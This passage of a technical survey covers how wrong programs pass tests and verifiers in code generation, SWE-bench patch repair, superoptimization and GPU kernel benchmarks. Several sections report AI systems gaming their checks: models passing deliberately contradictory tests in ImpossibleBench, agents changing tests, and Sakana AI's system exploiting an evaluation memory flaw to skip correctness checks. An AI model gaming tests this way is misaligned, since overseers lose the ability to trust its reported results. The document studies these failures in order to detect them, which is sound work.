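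The stronger model makes few mistakes, but they are subtle, and the tests miss nearly a third of them. The weaker model's mistakes are mostly obvious, but it writes so few correct programs that incorrect ones still make up a large share of those that pass.

Repeated sampling therefore cannot always make up for a weaker model. In this example, the weaker model's accuracy is capped at 78%, so even with unlimited samples it would not match the stronger model's accuracy with one. Stroebl and colleagues found several models whose cap was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one sample.

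A user who tests one program from each model is better off with the stronger model. Researchers need to write harder tests as models improve, because tests that catch most of an old model's mistakes may miss many of a new model's. These measurements only cover models up to GPT-4o's generation, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the current rates may be quite different.

### Accepted solutions in programming contests

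Extra tests can introduce errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, re-examined the 1.18 million tests that AlphaCode's researchers had generated and found that only 67.1% were valid inputs. For example, a task may be to order jobs so that each comes after those it depends on. If an altered input makes two jobs depend on each other, no such order exists, and a correct program may crash or return nonsense.

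Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, on the tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, because some inputs were invalid and because many problems have several correct answers but the dataset accepted only one. Such tests also reject most wrong programs, so a low rate of false acceptance isn't enough to show that a test set is good.

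To make better tests, Wang and colleagues had one language model write a program that generates inputs and another write a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. They then ran a known correct solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs. The number of tests per problem stayed about the same, but almost twice as many problems had tests that reliably accepted correct programs and rejected incorrect ones.

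Tests with only valid inputs can still accept many wrong programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports results for 2,000 problems after invalid inputs were removed. On problems with a single correct answer, the original CodeContests tests accepted about 24% of wrong submissions, and tests from HardTests, a newer dataset, accepted about 21%.

Official contest tests are stronger, but they also miss errors. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted for 106 problems. They gave coding agents (language models that can run code and use other tools) only a problem's description and one correct solution, and had them write up to 50 tests to expose mistakes. The agents had no access to the submissions or the official tests.

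A disagreement counted as an error only after several checks:

- Eight accepted solutions voted on the correct output, and a slow but simple program settled disputes.
- A separate program, written from the problem description, confirmed that the input was valid.
- A further sample of 80 accepted submissions per problem voted on each result found by the main agent. This overturned 125 of 729 apparent errors, and rounding differences accounted for another 15.

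The main agent's tests exposed 589 wrong submissions, 2.9% of those checked. Together, five agents found 906, or 4.4%. Both figures are lower limits. People reviewed a sample of 203 and overturned none. The official tests were slightly better than any single agent's at catching submissions that AtCoder had already rejected.

Xie and colleagues also studied programs that language models wrote for 41 recent problems from another site, Codeforces. Of 1,964 attempts, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests in the problem description. At least 63 of these, or 10.6%, were wrong. The models sometimes shared mistakes here too. For 15 test inputs, more programs agreed on a wrong output than on the correct one, so a system that chose the most common output would have been wrong.

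More tests usually reduce false acceptance. In a sample of 300 problems, generated tests cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026). *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that extra tests helped less and less as the number of generated tests rose up to fivefold. How the tests are made matters more, since methods that used a correct solution did better than those that did not at every test-suite size.

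### Accepted patches in software repair

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real problems in Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs held-out tests that the project's developers wrote along with their own fix, the reference patch. Those tests check that the developers' fix works, and may not catch mistakes in a different patch.

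Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. They first found the code that affects the changed lines or depends on them. A language model then wrote tests for the parts of this code that the existing tests did not run. Next, a model wrote wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and then wrote new tests to reject them. This resembles Bergadano and Gunetti's loop from the section on mathematical results, with a language model supplying the alternative programs.

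The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% because about 21% of its accepted patches failed. The second-ranked agent lost about 16% of its accepted patches and moved into first place. Among agents with similar scores, a higher score therefore did not guarantee fewer false acceptances.

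Three other audits used different methods. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of a project's developer tests instead of the benchmark's selection. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model to SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set called Lite, and reports error rates only for the tasks where those tests exposed a weakness. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a model wrote tests for each accepted patch, trying to find cases where it behaved differently from the reference patch.

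| Audit | Accepted patches checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| *UTBoost*, weak tasks in Verified | 584 | 15.7% |
| *UTBoost*, weak tasks in Lite | 599 | 28.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Proof* | not stated | 26.8% |

These percentages estimate different quantities because the audits cover different patches and tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, also warn that a patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. In the audit of 877 patches, generated tests found differences in behavior in 260. People inspected 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They were uncertain about the other 51, usually because it was unclear what the program should do.

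*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 verdicts from Yu and colleagues' tests, all on Django tasks. Of 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected, 8 were correct. Seven of these had failed because a test required a detail of the reference patch, such as a particular function name, that was not in the task description. Of 30 patches that had passed the stronger tests, 3 were wrong. Overall, the stronger tests accepted about four times as many patches as they rejected, so correcting both kinds of mistake could well raise the estimated number of wrong patches. However, a sample of 90 from one project is too small to tell.

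Tests that reject correct patches are a serious problem on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). A separate revision of the benchmark changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required particular text, types or orderings that the description did not specify.

### When a model writes its own tests

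People who report software problems rarely supply a test, so many repair systems write their own. If the model misreads the report, the patch and the test may contain the same mistake.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, generated a patch and a test for each of 449 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the held-out tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated test, and 58 of these (33.0%) failed the held-out tests.

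The models then revised patches that had failed the generated test, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, another 22 patches passed, but 14 of them failed the held-out tests. Including the revised patches raised Claude's overall rate of such failures to 25.5% and GPT-4o's to 35.9%. Patches that passed after revision were therefore much less likely to be correct than those that passed on the first attempt, but they were all for tasks on which the first attempt had failed, which were probably harder. As in the example with easy and hard tasks, the rate would have risen even if revision itself did no harm.

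In one case, a website had to display stored data as JSON. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch passed that test but failed a held-out test with data that cannot be written as JSON.

Tests that an agent writes for itself can be almost uninformative. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. They finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the held-out tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

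Allowing more rounds of revision has no effect once a program passes every visible test. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a run of 55 cases in which the model never revised its code because every first attempt passed the visible tests. Five of those programs failed the held-out tests.

### Chance errors and programs aimed at the tests

A model may produce a spurious program by making a mistake in implementing the specification that no visible test exposes. Its training or instructions may also lead it to produce whatever passes, for instance by treating the tested inputs as special cases or by changing the tests. The probability f covers both cases, but they need different remedies. More varied tests catch chance mistakes, but a model led to produce whatever passes may adapt to any tests it can see.

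In most of these studies, chance errors are the more likely explanation. AtCoder contestants could not see the official tests, so they could hardly have written programs to fit them. An agent working on a SWE-bench task also cannot see the held-out tests, though its model may have seen them or the reference patch in its training data. Stroebl and colleagues sampled each program independently, without telling the model which earlier ones had failed.

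The revision experiment is harder to interpret because the models could see the generated tests. Ahmed and colleagues also ran a version that told the models only whether the patch had passed. This should have made the newly passing patches more reliable if the models had mainly been copying details from the tests. But 8 of Claude's 14 newly passing patches failed the held-out tests, compared with 14 of 22 when it could see the test and the extra debugging information. GPT-4o's failure rate was slightly higher without the test and debugging information. The samples are small, but the results fit the explanation that these tasks were simply harder.

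In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed an experiment that can separate the two causes. They changed the tests for existing tasks to contradict the written specification, and told models to follow the specification. A correct program must then fail, and a program with an accidental mistake is very unlikely to give the exact wrong answer that the altered test requires, so a pass is strong evidence that the model aimed at the tests.

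Several leading models of 2025 passed many of the impossible tests on repair tasks, but far fewer on short contest problems. Instructions made a large difference, especially one to stop and report a faulty test. Hiding the tests nearly stopped models from passing the impossible ones, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks.

The experiment also tested longer searches, which allowed several submissions with feedback instead of one. On average, this raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary repair tasks and from 33% to 38% on one set of impossible tasks, where passing means violating the specification.

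In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents exploited the tests in *ImpossibleBench* more often when they kept notes from earlier tasks in which changing a test had been the right thing to do. The increase was larger for newer models in the same family.

Repeated sampling leaves p and f unchanged, so the odds that a passing program is correct stay the same on each task. Training against tests changes the model. It rewards every program that passes, including spurious ones, and could therefore raise f. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this but did not test it. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each version of the contest tests. The version trained on the better tests scored higher on a separate benchmark, with 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium-difficulty problems. The weaker tests may have rewarded spurious programs, but they also rejected many correct ones, and the benchmark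 scores do not separate the two effects.

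## Wrong programs accepted by the verifier as well as the tests

Verifiers can accept incorrect programs too. A verifier's model of the machine or language may contain errors, its code may have bugs, and its check may cover only the first few passes through a loop. A program may also be correct only under a condition that nobody wrote down. Sometimes the software that runs the checks has a flaw that lets a program avoid them.

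### Training against two verifiers

In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to rewrite x86-64 machine code to run faster. They collected 25,141 functions from open-source C projects and kept 3,129 for the final evaluation, in which the network wrote ten candidates per function. A candidate counted as an improvement if it passed a set of random tests and two verifiers, and if its estimated running time was shorter than that of the gcc compiler's output at an aggressive optimization setting.

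The first verifier was STOKE's bounded verifier. The second came from *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019). The checks covered at most four loop iterations and had a 150-second limit.

The network first learned to imitate gcc. In the second stage of training, called SILO, it generated its own rewrites. Whenever a rewrite was faster and passed every check, it replaced gcc's version as the training example, even if the rewrite was wrong.

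Shypula and colleagues noticed that training was exploiting gaps in the tests and bugs in the verifiers' models of x86-64, so they also checked the apparent improvements by hand. Two people reviewed more than 80%, and one person reviewed the rest.

| Training | Functions improved, according to the tests and verifiers | Functions improved, after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of gcc only | 1.2% | 1.0% |
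| Imitation, then SILO | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Imitation, then standard reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Human reviewers rejected about 29% of the SILO improvements that had passed the tests and both verifiers. SILO found more false improvements than standard reinforcement learning, but also more than six times as many correct ones. The network trained only to imitate gcc also produced a few false improvements, although it had not yet been rewarded for passing the checks.

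Most of the false improvements deleted the code after a branch. One function, smtp_is_end, returns 1 if a string starts with a period followed by a line-break character, and 0 otherwise. The network's version always returns 0. It still compares the first character with a period and jumps if they match, but the code that should run after the jump is missing. Both verifiers reported that the two versions were equivalent. Random tests can easily miss this error too, because the function should return 1 for only about one in 32,768 strings of random bytes.

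When Shypula and colleagues removed the jump, which does not change what the program does, both verifiers correctly reported that the rewrite differed from the original program. The bug was therefore in how the verifiers handled jumps. Churchill and colleagues prove that their method is sound, but the released software can still contain mistakes. Earlier studies had used both verifiers on code with branches or loops, but a network that learns from every rewrite that passes is much more likely to find such a bug and use it again.

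### Errors in the model of the machine

Many verifiers depend on handwritten formulas for each machine instruction, and Strata exposed errors in 50 of these formulas. In *Minotaur*, Liu, Mada and Regehr (2023) describe a superoptimizer for LLVM that concentrates on vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. They wrote formulas for 165 of these instructions and compared them with the results of running the instructions on random inputs. They quickly found 11 cases where a formula gave a wrong result and three where a formula produced a query that the solver couldn't process.

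One of the wrong formulas was for an instruction that averages two numbers, rounding up. It failed when the sum overflowed, like the expression (x + y)/2 in the first section. For the 8-bit numbers 200 and 100, the instruction returns 150, but a formula that keeps only 8 bits of the sum gives 22. A verifier with that formula would accept a rewrite that replaced the instruction with ordinary 8-bit addition and a shift, and its proof would be valid for the formula but not for the real processor. Tests on a real processor would reject the rewrite almost immediately, because about half of all random pairs overflow. This is a reason to keep running tests even when a rewrite must also pass a verifier.

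Tests can't reveal every error of this kind. In LLVM's intermediate representation, a variable the program has never set may have an *undefined value*, which can be a different number each time the program reads it. If x is undefined, x + x might be 3 + 4 = 7, whereas 2x is always even. Replacing 2x with x + x is therefore wrong in LLVM, even though the two expressions are equal for every number a test could use.

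Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built *Alive2*, a verifier that takes such values into account. It checks whether the optimized code behaves only in ways that the original code could have. They ran it on LLVM's unit tests and reported 47 bugs, 28 of which the developers had fixed by publication.

Some of these bugs arose because developers disagreed about what the language means. LLVM has a "select" instruction, which picks one of two values, and a special value called "poison", which marks the result of certain invalid operations. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible rules for combining the two, and the compiler used several of them in different places. An optimization can be correct under one rule and wrong under another, so two optimizations that follow different reasonable rules may together produce a wrong program. No verifier can settle which optimizations are correct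 until people agree on a rule. Lopes and colleagues' work led to eight changes to LLVM's language manual.

*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) reports that LLVM's developers now rely on Alive2 because manual testing does not reliably catch mistakes with undefined values and poison. Any remaining error in Alive2 could therefore affect many optimizations.

### Right for four iterations, wrong on the fifth

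Suppose a function sums an array using a loop that handles one number per iteration. A rewrite sums only the first four numbers, or fewer if the array is shorter. It is correct for every array of up to four numbers, so it passes a bounded check of four iterations. With 32-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ arrays of length four alone, so this check covers far more inputs than any test set. But the rewrite is wrong on almost every longer array, and a superoptimizer would select it because it is faster. Sketch's checks on inputs from 0 to 8 can likewise miss errors outside that range.

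A single test with a long array would probably expose this error. It can go undetected if the tests also use only short arrays, perhaps because the test generator discards inputs that take too long.

Alive2 copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and ignores any run that would need more iterations. The right number of copies depends on the optimization. Lopes and colleagues recommend at least two for optimizations that don't change the loop's structure. Some optimizations combine 32 iterations into one, so Alive2 must copy the original loop's body 64 times to check two iterations of the new loop.

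A proof by induction can cover any number of iterations. Churchill and colleagues explain their 2019 method with two functions that flip every bit in an array. The first handles one number per iteration. The second handles two at a time, after dealing with the first number separately if the length is odd. To compare them, the verifier looks for a relation between their states, such as "both have the same amount of the array left to process". It then has to prove that:

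- the relation holds when the second function enters its loop
- two iterations of the first loop and one of the second preserve it
- whenever one loop ends, the other ends too, with the same results.

Together these prove that the functions are equivalent for arrays of any length. The method uses test runs to guess the relation and a solver to prove it. A bad guess can't cause a false acceptance, because the proof then fails and the verifier returns "unknown". Churchill and colleagues used this method to verify a hand-optimized string-length function from a standard C library.

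These proofs are too slow and fail too often to guide a search. *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (Churchill, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a bounded check to guide the search towards faster code, and a fully sound proof to decide whether to accept the result. This method made 13 string functions in Google Native Client, Chrome's system for running untrusted code safely, 25% faster on average. A rewrite that was right only for the first four loop iterations could pass the bounded check, but it would fail the final proof.

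Minotaur also uses Alive2, but avoids the problem by optimizing only code fragments that do not span several loop iterations. It therefore needs no bound, but it cannot improve the loop as a whole.

Alive2 has other limitations besides its bound on loops:

- It treats each input to a function as either fully defined or fully undefined, although in LLVM a few bits of a number can be undefined while the rest are not.
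- It assumes that calling another function never changes a local variable, even if that function has the variable's address.
- It supports 54 of LLVM's 258 standard built-in functions that do not depend on the processor. If an apparent error may be due to an unsupported feature, it lists the feature instead of reporting an error.
- It relies on the solver Z3 and on LLVM's own code for reading programs.

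Lopes and colleagues chose these compromises to avoid false alarms, which would make compiler developers stop using the tool. A missed bug leaves an existing compiler no worse than before, but it can lead a superoptimizer to accept a wrong rewrite. Unsupported features are harmless if the superoptimizer rejects every rewrite that Alive2 can't verify. The loop bound and the first two limitations in the list are riskier, because they can cause Alive2 to report that a wrong rewrite is correct.

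### Conditions that nobody stated

Suppose code adds the number at address r to the number at address p, and then adds the number at r to the number at address q. A faster version reads the number at r only once and uses it for both additions. If the number at r is 5 and the numbers at p and q are both 1, both versions change the numbers at p and q to 6.

The two versions give different results if p and r are the same address, which programmers call *aliasing*. The original code doubles the shared number from 5 to 10, then adds 10 to the 1 at q, giving 11. The faster code still adds 5, giving 6, so it is correct only if the memory at p and the memory at r do not overlap. A verifier that covers all possible addresses would reject the rewrite, but one whose formulas rule out overlap between different pointers would accept it. Tests with random addresses would almost never expose the mistake.

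Rejecting all such rewrites would also be wasteful, since many programs never call the code with overlapping addresses. *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) describes a superoptimizer that accepts a rewrite together with a *precondition*, a statement about the inputs that guarantees that the two versions agree. The precondition must also allow useful inputs, because any rewrite is correct under a precondition that no input satisfies. The superoptimizer combines testing, program analysis and a solver to find a precondition and prove it sufficient, even for code with loops. The resulting programs were often several times as fast as those from production compilers.

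The proof is useful only if the precondition stays with the code. A program can check whether the addresses overlap and, if they do, run the original instead of the fast version. If someone copies the fast version into another program without the check, it may become a spurious program even though the proof was valid.

Compilers have similar problems with their rewrite rules. For example, a compiler can replace unsigned division by c with a shift, but only under the precondition that c is a power of two. Menendez and Nagarakatte (2016) write in *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM* that developers usually fix an incorrect rule by strengthening its precondition. Their tool, Alive-Infer, generates examples where a rule works and examples where it fails, then searches for a condition that separates them. This is similar to a CEGIS loop, except that it searches for a condition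 instead of a program.

### GPU code and faulty measurements

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computation in modern AI systems. The programs that run on them, called *kernels*, use thousands of parallel threads and are hard to write well, so many companies now use language models to search for faster ones. An evaluation program usually runs each kernel on a few inputs, compares its output with a reference written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and measures its speed. A flaw in the evaluation program can let a kernel get a high score without doing the computation.

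In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. According to Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In some cases, this let the system avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this and apologized in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

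The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that its system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. The average fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Some kernels passed the benchmark's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

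*Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the case as a failure of specification. A kernel may be presented as working for a whole class of inputs when the benchmark has tested only one size. Such a kernel is an ordinary spurious program, and more varied tests would help catch it. More tests would not have caught the kernels that exploited the memory flaw, because those kernels avoided the comparison with the reference.

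In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) rechecked kernels that seven language models wrote for 250 KernelBench problems. They added hidden tests that multiply the original test inputs, which are all between 0 and 1, by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with 0 and leave the rest unchanged, but it returned its input whenever the input had the size used in the tests. It passed the original tests because they had no negative inputs, and it appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The negated inputs exposed the error, which testing other sizes would have missed.

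The best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. But much of the drop came from comparing them against a faster PyTorch setting. The hidden tests affected 14% of the problems, mostly simple ones. Afterwards, two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still appeared faster than PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and people judged four of those to be real exploits. Other exploits may remain, since people reviewed only the kernels that both models had flagged.

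Exploits are more common in some agent systems. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that repeatedly optimizes kernels on a new NVIDIA benchmark. Their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to exploit the evaluation. The team also removed problems whose wording let the agent score highly without writing a faster kernel.

A kernel can also pass a faulty check by accident. To allow for rounding errors, the usual comparison with the reference accepts any difference below a fixed tolerance. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. For 4,096 similar numbers, each fraction is about 0.00024, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes if the tolerance is 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that passed because of a fixed tolerance without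 doing the required work. The language model was not optimizing against the benchmark. An automatic check for cheating also missed both kernels because it looked only for calls to existing libraries.

The developers of KernelBench have repaired many of its problems, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that new exploits appear after they fix the known ones, and are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel and comparing its speed with the hardware's limits. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision, so the multiplication must take at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, it has probably skipped some of the work, or the timer is wrong. This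 check doesn't depend on the test inputs, but it misses wrong kernels with plausible speeds.

Other projects test kernels under more realistic conditions or add more checks. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI system and measures the accuracy of the resulting model, so old results left in memory soon cause visible errors. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system in which each kernel must pass 12 checks, including memory-safety checks and a daily audit of the commands its agents ran.

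### Cheaper proofs

An equivalence proof would rule out many of these failures, since a kernel that returned its input or a list of zeros would not be equivalent to the reference. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) presents Volta, the first tool to produce such proofs for GPU kernels. Volta runs both programs with symbols instead of numbers as inputs, which gives a formula for each output, and then determines whether the formulas are equal.

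If two parallel threads use the same memory location and at least one writes to it, the result may depend on which goes first. Tests can easily miss such an error because it may appear only in very rare runs. Volta looks for these conflicts while running the program in one fixed order. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if it finds none, every other order gives the same formulas, so Volta does not have to try them.

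Volta checked the formulas in under three minutes on every benchmark, including matrix multiplication and the attention calculations in language models. That is very slow compared with STOKE, but kernels are also slow to test. Lange and colleagues write that compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, so a proof for one of these kernels takes only a few times as long as compiling it. A system that generates a few kernels at a time could therefore try to find a proof for every kernel that passes its tests.

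Volta needs the input sizes and the number of threads in advance, so a proof for one size does not cover another. It also treats the inputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. The simplest way to compute softmax is to raise e to the power of each input and divide each result by their sum. A safer version first subtracts the largest input from all of them, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. For an input of 100, the simple version computes e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so it returns an invalid result, while the safer version works. Volta proves the two equivalent, so it would also accept a rewrite that replaced the safer version with the simple one, though tests with large inputs would catch the error.

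Several groups published further work on checking GPU kernels in autumn 2026, including *Racer*, *RESOLVE* and *The Output-Space Hypothesis*. Language-model agents helped write the reference kernels in *Racer*. If a reference kernel is wrong, proving that a new kernel is equivalent to it shows only that the new kernel has the same error.

Language models are also making it easier to prove ordinary code correct. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses them to turn specific compiler rewrites into general rules, which a tool such as Alive2 can then verify. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) combines them with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If Lean checks every step, a solver bug cannot cause a wrong translation to be accepted, but an error in the model of LLVM still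 can.
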